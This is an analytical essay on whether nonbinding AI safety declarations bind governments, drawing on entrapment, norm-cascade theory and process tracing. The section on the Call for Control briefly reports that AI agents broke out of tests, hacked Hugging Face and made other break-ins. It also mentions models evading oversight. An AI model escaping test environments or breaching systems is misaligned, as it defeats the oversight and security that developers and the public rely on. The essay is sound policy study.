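| Condition | EU enlargement | Britain and cluster munitions | Helsinki | AI declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community whose opinion matters | Strong | Moderate | Weak before 1985 | Weak |
| A clear prior commitment | Fairly clear | Clear | Fairly clear | Mostly vague |
| A public forum | Frequent summits | Treaty conferences | Review conferences | Summits, with no review of earlier promises |
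| Challengers with standing | Havel, Germany, the Commission | A cabinet minister, campaigners, former commanders | Dissidents, Western governments | Few governments |
| No acceptable counter-argument | Nearly | Eventually | Only in part | Rarely |

The AI summits have no fixed membership, and the governments that attend share little besides an interest in AI and can't expel one another. A government could lose some goodwill by ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, but it wouldn't lose votes, subsidies or a seat. EU members belong to a community with closer ties and stronger penalties, so entrapment is more plausible among them than between the United States and China.

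The declarations also pair safety with other values. The title of the ministers' statement at Seoul lists it with innovation and inclusivity, and a government that neglects one can claim to be serving another. Schimmelfennig warned that governments can escape entrapment more easily when a community's standards are ambiguous or inconsistent. The Seoul promise on risk thresholds gives critics the most to work with, but the summits have nothing like the Helsinki review conferences, where governments had to listen to complaints about their conduct. A standing agenda item at each summit on what signatories had done about the previous text would take little effort and would give critics a forum.

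The challengers' standing is also a problem. Most of the leaders behind the September 2026 call govern countries without a leading AI company, so a government that hosts one can reply that they give up nothing by calling for restraint. Germany was a better challenger on enlargement because it expected to pay a large share of the bill. Scientists and campaigners don't have this handicap, and campaigners have had some success on related issues. Rosert and Sauer noted in *How not to stop the killer robots* that governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with putting autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda, though that is still far from the legally binding rules these campaigners want.

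### Three ways out

A government that wants to escape its commitments can redefine safety as security. Safety covers accidents, systems that slip out of human control, and misuse, whereas security suggests spies, criminals and hostile states. Britain made this switch in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A government that has done so can cite its work on cyberattacks as proof that it is keeping its word. The switch is not always an evasion, because the risk that models will help someone build a biological weapon belongs under both headings. Specific wording makes the switch harder to use as an escape. The Seoul ministers named models that evade human oversight, so a challenger can ask what the government is doing about those.

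A government can also avoid being held to its words by claiming that winning the race is the safe course. In Krebs and Jackson's terms, it accepts the frame, that advanced AI is dangerous, but rejects the implication that it should hold back. It argues that if a careful country leads, that country can set the standards and deal with the dangers before a reckless one creates them. American officials have relied on versions of this argument. It is hard to rebut because it depends on what a rival would do and often on secret intelligence. A challenger can still ask how large a lead would be enough and what the government would do with the time it gained. If the government can't name a point at which it would slow down, it is using the language of safety to defend a race. Two rivals can also make the claim at the same time, in which case at least one of them must be wrong.

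Finally, a government can leave the forum. It might refuse to sign the next text, send a junior official or move the discussion to a body where it has more control, as the United States did on cluster munitions by keeping to the separate talks. Governments can also leave treaties. Lithuania, citing the threat from Russia, withdrew from the cluster munitions ban, effective March 2025. But leaving a treaty requires formal notice with reasons, and other members can protest. A government can abandon a nonbinding declaration just by no longer mentioning it, and critics may not notice for years.

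### Signs that a government is trapped

Most evidence of entrapment is public, whereas evidence that a leader fears voters may be in private memos. If entrapment is working, we would expect critics to quote the declaration to the government in front of other signatories, and the government to treat the contradiction as something it must answer. A government that defends itself by appealing to the declaration's values still accepts the declaration as a standard. If it dismisses the declaration and loses nothing, entrapment has failed.

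The government's arguments should then shift from principle to detail. Suppose a minister says in March that compulsory testing of AI models is unnecessary, and in October, after other governments have quoted the declaration she signed, disputes only the cost and the starting date. She would be acting like the members that endorsed enlargement and then fought over trade concessions. Each concession should also become the starting point for the next demand, as the 1993 promise did.

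Silence counts as evidence only if the researcher can show that officials opposed the policy beforehand. Otherwise they may have had no objection, or no interest in the subject. The researcher also has to rule out other reasons for the change, such as the country's leading company deciding that it wanted compulsory testing for its competitors. The most persuasive case would be a government that gave way shortly after others confronted it with its own words, even though its interests had not changed and its internal papers showed that it still opposed the policy.

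## Norm cascades: whether endorsement spreads and lasts

Rhetorical entrapment requires someone to confront a government with its own words. A government can also adopt a policy without being confronted, because most of its peers have adopted it and it doesn't want to be the exception. If AI declarations work this way, a text with few signatories could still matter by starting a norm cascade.

### The life cycle of a norm

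Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described the process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm emerges when people they called norm entrepreneurs persuade governments that some practice is wrong. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw wounded soldiers left to die after the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found the Red Cross. Governments soon agreed to treat medics and the wounded as neutral.

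If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades. After that, governments join mainly because they want a good reputation with other states, even if few of their citizens are asking for the change. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and lawyers follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it. Women's right to vote has reached this stage, and governments no longer defend their decision to grant it.

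Women's suffrage also shows how to recognise a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research which found that before about 1930 countries usually gave women the vote after a strong domestic campaign, while later adopters often faced much less pressure at home. If a government adopts a rule soon after many others have, and few of its own voters or companies wanted it, the other governments' example probably had some influence.

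Finnemore and Sikkink reported that tipping rarely happens before about a third of the world's states have adopted a norm. The landmine ban fits this well, since about 60 states supported it by May 1997 and 122 signed the treaty that December. But the third is a rule of thumb from a few cases, and which states adopt the norm matters too. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they made mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. A norm can still cascade without every critical state, as the landmine ban did without the United States, Russia or China.

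Fast adoption does not prove a cascade, because governments may all be reacting to the same accident, or one powerful country may be pressing each of them separately.

### How one missing adopter stops a cascade

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how fragile cascades can be. His example was a crowd that might riot, but the model applies equally well to 100 states. Each state has a threshold, the number of others that must adopt a norm before it will. One state has a threshold of 0, the next 1, and so on up to 99.

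A state's threshold is the number of other states that must adopt a norm before it will. If 100 states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the state with a threshold of 0 adopts alone, which is enough for the state with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 adopt. If one state's threshold rises from 1 to 2, only the first state adopts, because every other state is waiting for at least two. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of adopters falls from 100 to 1. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the states in the second case cared much less about the norm.

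The gap can also come later. If the state with a threshold of 30 refuses to adopt under any circumstances, the cascade stops at 30 adopters, and the 69 states behind it never move. In this model, a campaigner can then gain far more adopters by persuading a reluctant state than a willing one. Persuading the state with a threshold of 31, the most willing of the 69, adds only one adopter, because the next state is waiting for 32. Persuading the state with a threshold of 80 also brings the total to 31, but the state waiting for 31 then joins, followed by the one waiting for 32, and so on until there are 80 adopters.

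Real governments care about who has signed as well as how many. If a government will restrain its AI companies only if the United States does, 150 other signatures won't meet its threshold. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so the model can't predict whether a particular norm will spread. It does explain why a slow start is weak evidence that other governments are hostile, and why a long list of willing signatories is weak evidence that reluctant governments will follow.

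### The moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests

A recent precedent concerns missiles that destroy satellites. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with such a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of missiles that hit satellites directly from the ground, sea or air. The United States made this political commitment alone, without a treaty.

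Canada followed in May 2022 and New Zealand in July, and Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France joined by the end of the year. In December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The remaining EU members joined as a group in 2023, bringing the total to 37 countries.

Eighty percent of the UN's 193 members voted in favor, far more than a third, but only 19 percent had made the pledge themselves. Well over 100 governments asked every state for a pledge that they had not made. Most of them had no such missile, so their pledges would have changed nothing.

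Four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. Only the United States made the pledge. India abstained on the resolution, and Russia and China voted against it. They objected that the pledge did not limit existing weapons, and they preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space. Their objection has some merit, because the United States gave up little. It had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it has more satellites to lose to debris than any other country.

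No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after Harris's announcement. But there were only four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If tests happened at random at that rate, three years without one would occur about 45 percent of the time even if the pledge had no effect. The case shows that a nonbinding commitment can spread quickly among allies and win a large vote without winning over the states whose conduct it is meant to change. Unlike the later AI texts, it also had the advantage that a leading military power went first.

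### How norms weaken and die

A norm that has spread can also disappear. In *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that decline usually starts when some states violate a norm and others do not punish them. Further states then see little reason to comply, so violations can cascade as adoption once did. Norms are more vulnerable without central enforcement, and imprecise norms can collapse quickly when circumstances change fast. Sometimes a competing norm replaces the old one.

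The norm against unrestricted submarine warfare collapsed rapidly. In the 1930s most naval powers accepted a rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany, which had accepted the rule, dropped it in stages after war began in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. The rule was legally binding and far more precise than anything in the AI declarations.

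Open disagreement about a norm is not necessarily a sign of decline. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann separated disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. In a dispute over application, states accept the norm but disagree about which cases it covers or what it requires, and arguing about this can strengthen the norm by making its meaning clearer. In a dispute over validity, states deny that it should be a norm at all, and it weakens if many of them do so. For example, a government that says a new model is too small to need a safety test is disputing the application of a testing norm, while one that says governments have no business testing models is disputing its validity.

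### What would have to spread

In the AI declarations, governments agree that AI should benefit everyone, that people should stay in control of it, and that countries should cooperate. These ideas could become norms, and they spread easily because they require so little. A norm that could constrain a state would be narrower, for example that a government does not let a company under its jurisdiction release a frontier model until independent evaluators have tested it for severe risks. An outsider could usually tell whether a government followed that norm.

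The critical states for this norm are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. Britain and France matter less, but they are home to Google DeepMind and Mistral respectively. Iceland can adopt the norm, but it has almost no AI development to restrain. Large markets are a partial exception. The European Union, which has its own AI law, can set conditions on models that foreign companies sell there.

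AI safety has many norm entrepreneurs but has had far fewer critical states willing to go first. In September 2025, more than 200 people called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. They included ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

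### Signatures and content at the United Nations

Counting signatures alone would suggest that AI norms have already cascaded. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, also without a vote, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. More than 140 countries co-sponsored that one, including the United States.

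The American resolution touched on the candidate norm by encouraging measures to test AI systems for risks before deployment, but it specified no particular test, named no models and excluded military uses. The Chinese resolution was mostly about access. Each government got wide support for the subject it preferred, and neither had to accept a limit on its own companies.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote, that governments had promised in the Global Digital Compact and mentioned again at Paris. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others meet. The consensus was brief. In February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members, 117 countries were in favour and two,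 the United States and Paraguay, were against. A week or so later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. Within two years it had gone from leading a UN resolution on AI to voting against the members of a scientific panel, and its partners imposed no penalty. Panke and Petersohn expect norms to start declining in this way. The obvious explanation is the change of president in 2025, which would mean that the United States had never internalised the norm.

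Other countries endorsed the US declaration on military AI after its text was weakened. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. The first version stated that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of that November left this out. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration. Most were American allies and partners, and neither China nor Russia was among them. Endorsers agreed that militaries should test AI systems rigorously and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways, but each country judged its own compliance.

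Endorsement has declined over a separate series of summits on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the first call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number, but not China, backed the next text in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

| Text | Led by | Support | What endorsers said about safety testing | US | China |
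|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | Consensus, over 120 co-sponsors | Encouraged testing before deployment | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | China | Consensus, over 140 co-sponsors | Little; mainly about access | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain | Consensus | Created a panel to summarise the science | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI | United States | 58 countries by late 2024 | Militaries should test their own systems | Yes | No |
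| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | 90 countries | Recognised voluntary measures led by industry | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 20 countries at launch | Mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation | No | No |

Endorsement of the summit declarations passed the one-third mark at New Delhi, reaching 47 percent of UN members. But the governments that joined there endorsed a text that no longer included the duty to test. No text in the table has both a firm demand for testing and the signatures of the two leading AI powers.

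### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the Call for Control at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their models. In September the heads of several AI companies asked for slower development.

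Støre gathered support informally. He said the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed by text message within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting. The resulting document was short and made three requests. The President of Finland published it in full.

The leaders wanted mandatory testing, common standards, incident reports and possibly a UN institution. They also wanted outside evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks, and every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The leaders did not ask for a slowdown. Stubb described the options as competing, cooperating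 or braking, and said he preferred cooperating.

Besides Norway and Finland, the first signatories were:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Commission
- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea is also missing from the list. The call's 20 countries make up about a tenth of the UN, far short of the third, or 65 countries, that the rule of thumb sets for tipping. The greater problem is that few signatories host a leading AI company. Some have other leverage, such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but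 the leaders asked for nothing that would use that leverage.

Critics doubted that the call would achieve much. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. When a Norwegian interviewer asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he conceded the point but replied that governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic tool available, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. Spielkamp's objection about speed is strong. But existing EU and US laws can't oblige other countries to test anything, and both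 the EU and the United States can enforce those laws during negotiations.

### Whether the call restores what New Delhi lost

The call restores most of the lost content. The New Delhi endorsers had left safety to voluntary measures, but the leaders behind the call asked for compulsory tests with outside evaluators, which is more than governments wrote even at Bletchley. The call also includes the thresholds from Seoul again, though they are still undefined. It lacks only an equivalent of Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm.

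The United States and China both signed the Bletchley warning in 2023, but by September 2026 neither had signed the call, which makes the same warning more sharply. Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore endorsed both the New Delhi text and the call, so their signatures in February evidently didn't mean they were content with voluntary measures. They had accepted the strongest text that a group including the United States would agree to.

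The United States stayed out and also spoke against global control of AI. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. But he also said his government had "engaged frontier labs on testing and evaluation", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

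In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the United States disputes the validity of international oversight. Its position on testing is milder and closer to a dispute over application. Kratsios presented tests as something his government could be proud of, so he was disputing who should organise them and whether they should be compulsory. The call combines oversight and testing, so a government that objects to a UN institution can refuse the whole text without saying whether it opposes testing. A separate text on testing would be harder to dismiss and would show more clearly which part of the norm Washington rejects.

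### Spread after the launch

Some of the call's content has spread beyond its signatories. France did not sign in September, but in November it hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety, whose signatories named the Call for Control among the efforts that had laid the groundwork. Hungary, also absent from the September list, pressed in October for EU contact points that could react if a company lost control of a model, and for a pool of vetted independent evaluators, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). The Greek newspaper also reported that two signatories, Finland and Estonia, had asked the EU for arrangements to handle serious AI incidents. A cascade would need this kind of follow-up, although the summer's break-ins could have prompted it without any declaration.

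The Paris Call grew quickly. Its first state signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Five of the six had signed in September, so at first France was the only new country. The Dutch government's list then had nine. On 23 November Macron told a summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government had signed, as reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Although the number tripled in two weeks, this is weak evidence of a cascade because the numbers are small and the early adopters were the easiest to persuade. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the launch meeting, but the United States was not among the first signatories.

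The norm was still far from established at the Barbados meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reported that António Guterres asked member states to develop a risk-management framework "within the next year", with independent oversight. By the close he was describing a call to "begin discussions" on one. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers had never aimed for a treaty or binding rules. The scientific panel had begun work on the subject, and in September it published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI (WAM, 2026).

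Macron also proposed in his message to Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. That might do more than additional government signatures, because it would reach American and Chinese developers whatever their own governments had endorsed. But it would also make adoption harder to interpret, since a government or company might accept the principles to keep its customers and not because it had come to see untested models as unacceptable.

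## Which signs to look for and how to weigh them

A government might require AI companies to test their models because it endorsed a declaration, because its exporters need access to a foreign market, or because a model recently escaped its test environment. The resulting law could look the same in each case. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs signs, meaning observable events or records that are more likely if the declaration constrains the state than if it does not. A sign that fits this explanation is still weak evidence if it would probably have appeared anyway.

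### One checklist from four accounts

The third column of the table gives the rough chance of seeing each sign in a country where the declaration changed nothing. These are judgments, and a reader who knows the country well should adjust them.

| Sign | Account that predicts it | Chance if the declaration does not bind | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government does something costly that it used to oppose | Entrapment, norm cascade | Low, unless an incident or a lobby changed its mind | Budgets, statutes, earlier speeches |
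| Officials defend a departure from the text in the text's own terms | Audience costs, entrapment | Low | Parliamentary answers, interviews, letters to other governments |
| Opponents quote the text and then get a policy change | Entrapment, audience costs | Low | Parliamentary records, summit minutes, the revised policy |
| A commitment outlives the government that made it | Norm cascade, entrapment | About even | Budgets, staffing and mandates before and after the election |
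| Terms from the text enter law | Norm cascade | Moderate | Statutes, bills and their explanatory notes |
| States that did not sign follow the text anyway | Norm cascade | Moderate | Their statutes and regulators' rules |
| Governments bargain hard over wording | Audience costs, entrapment | Moderate | Successive negotiating drafts, statements at signing |
| A government refuses to sign | Audience costs, entrapment | Moderate | Its stated reasons, its conduct in the talks |
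| A signatory departs from the text and nobody mentions it | Cheap talk | High | Parliamentary records and newspapers from the weeks after |

Showing that a government reversed itself requires one record that it opposed a policy, such as a finance ministry's refusal to fund testing, and another that it later paid for the policy. The sacrifice should also be large enough to matter. A small institute costs a rich country almost nothing, whereas holding back a national company's best model would mean losing money and prestige.

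Officials often praise declarations while doing as they please, so a friendly mention in a speech is weak evidence that a declaration constrains them. It is stronger evidence if a minister drops a safety test and then argues that the declaration allowed her to. If opponents quote the declaration and she restores the test, a researcher should check that they quoted it before she acted and that she did roughly what they asked. It also helps to know whether the same opponents win concessions on subjects where they have no declaration to quote.

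Commitments can survive an election through inertia. An AI safety institute has staff on contracts and officials who defend it, and new ministers may be busy with other things. Its survival is better evidence that the commitment constrains the government if the new leaders attacked the institute while in opposition, and if it continued its work rather than just keeping its name.

Wording shared by a law and a declaration is better evidence of the declaration's influence when legislators were unlikely to choose it independently. Any legislator might write "safe and trustworthy", but few would independently define a severe risk by a model's ability to copy and adapt itself without human approval, as ministers did at Seoul. Even then, both texts may have borrowed from an earlier document, such as a company's safety policy. Legislators may also have planned the law for years and taken only its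 vocabulary from the summit.

The behaviour of non-signatories is the most ambiguous sign in the table. If they adopt the same policy as the signatories, a norm may have spread beyond the signatories, or signing may have made no difference. Timing can help distinguish these explanations. If both groups are reacting to an alarming incident, they should act at about the same time. If a norm is spreading, the holdouts should act later than most of their peers, and their officials should mention those peers.

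### Hard bargaining over words

The reason for treating tough negotiation as a sign comes from a model in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Two states both want to cooperate but prefer different deals, and each holds out until one gives in. They then decide repeatedly whether to keep the deal or cheat. If both expect any deal to collapse, neither has a reason to bargain seriously, because it can concede now and cheat later. Negotiators who spend nights arguing over a verb therefore probably expect the verb to matter. The only enforcement in the model is retaliation by the other state, so the argument can apply to a text that no court will interpret.

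States in Fearon's model hold out longer when they care more about the future, because they put more weight on the later benefits of a better deal. Halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay. An easy negotiation is harder to interpret. The states may think the words are worthless, but one state could also have conceded because only the other side's preferred deal would hold, in which case the model predicts that it concedes at once.

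The length of negotiations alone can mislead too, since India held back the New Delhi text to collect more signatories, not to settle a dispute. The words governments fought over are more useful evidence. In 2018 the United States objected to a UN resolution on refugees partly because it "affirms" a nonbinding compact and "calls upon" states to carry it out, according to the Heritage Foundation, which agreed with the objection. Few voters read the wording of a refugee resolution, so the objecting officials were probably worried about how others would use that wording later.

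### When a state refuses to sign

Refusing to sign a declaration annoys the host and invites criticism, so a government that refuses, as the United States and Britain did at Paris in 2025, seems to expect that signing would be worse for it. If signing had no consequences, a government that disliked the text could sign it and ignore it. On this argument, the most likely consequence is that others would hold the government to what it signed.

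The argument is strongest for the Global Compact for Migration, a nonbinding UN agreement that governments adopted in 2018. In *U.S. Ends Participation in the Global Compact on Migration* (2017), Secretary of State Tillerson announced that the United States was leaving the negotiations and said the process could undermine its right to enforce its own immigration laws. A year later, the US government added that the compact's supporters wanted to use it to build customary or "soft" law over the long term, as iNFOnews' *US intensifies opposition to UN global compact on migration* reported. A UN spokesman replied that the pact was nonbinding, but that did not address the American worry about what a nonbinding text might become. Other governments rejected the compact because they expected pressure to live up to it, according to The National Interest's *A Nonbinding UN Human Rights Agreement Can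 Still Be Powerful*.

Refusal may instead be a message to supporters at home. Business Recorder carried a report that right-wing and populist politicians had made the UN migration compact a target by late 2018, so a government could please them by rejecting it even if the text would never have constrained anyone. The American position has also changed with the presidency, while the compact's text has stayed the same. In the U.S. government's *Revised National Statement of the United States of America on the Adoption* (2021), the Biden administration spoke of recommitting to work with other governments on migration. In May 2026 the second Trump administration refused to take part in the UN's review of the compact, the Western Standard reported.

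These reversals fit the rival reading well, but they don't prove it. An administration that wants to restrict migration has more to fear from the same text than one that doesn't, so the fear of being held to it should also change with the presidency. A government can also have both motives.

Governments that signed but hedged are better evidence, because they were not trying to show anyone that they had refused. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Denmark, speaking also for Iceland, Lithuania, Malta and the Netherlands, told the General Assembly that the compact created no new legal obligations and did not further customary law. These governments would have had little reason to say so unless they thought an unqualified endorsement could be used against them, although some may also have wanted to reassure critics at home.

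Some experimental evidence suggests that officials dislike making promises they may not keep. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, surveyed 95 experienced Americans, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials. Each read about a trade agreement, with either an independent mechanism to punish violators or no formal mechanism, and said how likely they were to sign it. The researchers then told them there was a 50 percent chance their own country would fail to comply, and asked again. Willingness to sign fell substantially, whether or not the agreement could punish violators. People who put more weight on future rewards were the most reluctant.

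That result supports the argument from refusal, because it suggests that officials see a downside to breaking a promise even without formal penalties. However, the survey concerned a trade agreement with obligations definite enough to break, and the researchers had prompted all respondents to think about reputation and retaliation. Officials may not regard a declaration qualified by "as appropriate" as a promise at all.

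The military AI summit at A Coruña in February 2026 is a closer case. Its text had 20 principles and was more concrete than the two before it, and far fewer countries signed it. If signing a nonbinding text had no consequences, more specific wording should not have put anyone off. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even in a nonbinding document. But *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use in Military Domain* (Asia Financial) reports that delegates also blamed bad relations between the United States and its European allies, which would have reduced the number of signatures whatever the text contained.

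To separate the two readings for a particular refusal, a researcher could check whether the government objected in closed talks, before any voter could hear it, and whether it signed a later text that no longer contained the words it disliked. A government that refuses for show has less reason to do either. Even a sincere refusal shows only what officials expected, and they may have been wrong. It also removes a state that the text might have constrained, so the remaining signatories are more likely to have planned to comply anyway.

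### Four kinds of test

Political scientists use process tracing to examine the events within one case, usually in sequence, for evidence that favours one explanation over another. Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of a hypothesis in 1997, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) tabulates how passing or failing each one affects the hypothesis and its rivals.

A true explanation should pass a hoop test, so failing one counts heavily against an explanation. Passing adds only a little support, because false explanations often pass too. Smoking-gun evidence nearly proves an explanation, but most true explanations don't leave any, so its absence weakens an explanation only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds slightly in either direction, and a doubly decisive test settles the question whichever way it comes out.

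The table applies the tests to the hypothesis that a declaration binds a government, starting from a probability of 0.2. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Test | Example | Chance if it binds | Chance if it does not | Probability if found | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | A minister praises the declaration in a speech | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Hoop | The government made its decision after talks on the declaration began | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
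| Smoking gun | A leaked memo advises keeping a test so as not to breach the declaration | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Doubly decisive | Complete cabinet minutes give the declaration as the reason for a reversal | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and for recent AI policy it is almost out of reach, because governments keep cabinet minutes closed for decades. Collier warned against treating the categories rigidly, since the same document can count as a smoking gun for one researcher and a straw in the wind for another, depending on what they already know. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, went further and argued that the names are unnecessary. On their view, evidence differs only in how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another, which Bayes' rule expresses as a ratio:

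odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if the declaration binds ÷ chance if it does not)

The odds are the probability that the declaration binds divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose a government endorsed a declaration and opened an AI safety institute, then lost an election. The researcher starts with a 0.2 probability that the declaration constrains the state, because governments often sign what they already meant to do. She then learns that the institute survived under the new government. She puts the probability of that at 0.8 if the declaration constrains the state and 0.5 if it does not. Next she finds that officials in the new government cite the declaration to justify their decisions about testing. She puts the probability of this at 0.6 if the declaration constrains the state and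 0.1 if it does not. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance if it binds | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The institute survives | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Officials also cite the text | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.40 | 0.71 |
| Or she looks for citations and finds none | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

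The institute's survival raises the probability by only 9 points, to 0.29. The officials' reasons then raise it to 0.71. If she looks for such reasons and finds none, the probability falls to 0.15, below where she started, even though the institute is still open.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1, the assumed probability that officials would cite the text even if it had no influence on them. Speechwriters like to mention international agreements, so a sceptic might put it at 0.3 instead. The ratio is then 2 instead of 6, and the final probability is 0.44. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original ratios, someone who began at 0.1 would end at 0.52, and someone who began at 0.5 would end at 0.91. Fairfield and Charman suggested that researchers can report the ratios and let readers supply their own starting points. They would reserve the word "decisive" for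 evidence about 1,000 times as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, and the two signs together are only 9.6 times as likely if the declaration binds.

"If it does not bind" also covers several rival explanations, and Fairfield and Charman recommend naming each one. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is damning if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much less so if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Likewise, if security officials wanted to keep the institute for their own reasons, its chance of surviving might be 0.9 with or without the declaration, and its survival would be no evidence that the declaration binds. If only the defeated prime minister had cared about the institute, the chance might be 0.5 with the declaration and 0.1 without it, and survival would be quite strong evidence.

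More than one of the rival explanations may be true. An incident and a declaration can both contribute to a new testing law, and in a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier urges researchers to allow for such combinations. Fairfield and Charman do this by splitting the possibilities into separate hypotheses, for instance that the incident was the main cause, that the declaration was, or that the two mattered about equally. Each hypothesis then needs its own starting probability and its own estimates of how likely each sign would be if that hypothesis were true.

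Fairfield and Charman admitted that any numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. But two people who disagree about a declaration can at least use numbers to find out whether they disagree about the starting estimate or about how freely officials cite texts they don't care about. They can investigate the second disagreement by checking how often the same officials cite other declarations.

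### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is counting signatures, because a weak text attracts plenty of them. A signature may not even show agreement. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but it also signed a separate one with India that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reported. The second declaration makes it harder to count the American signature on the first as support for safety rules.

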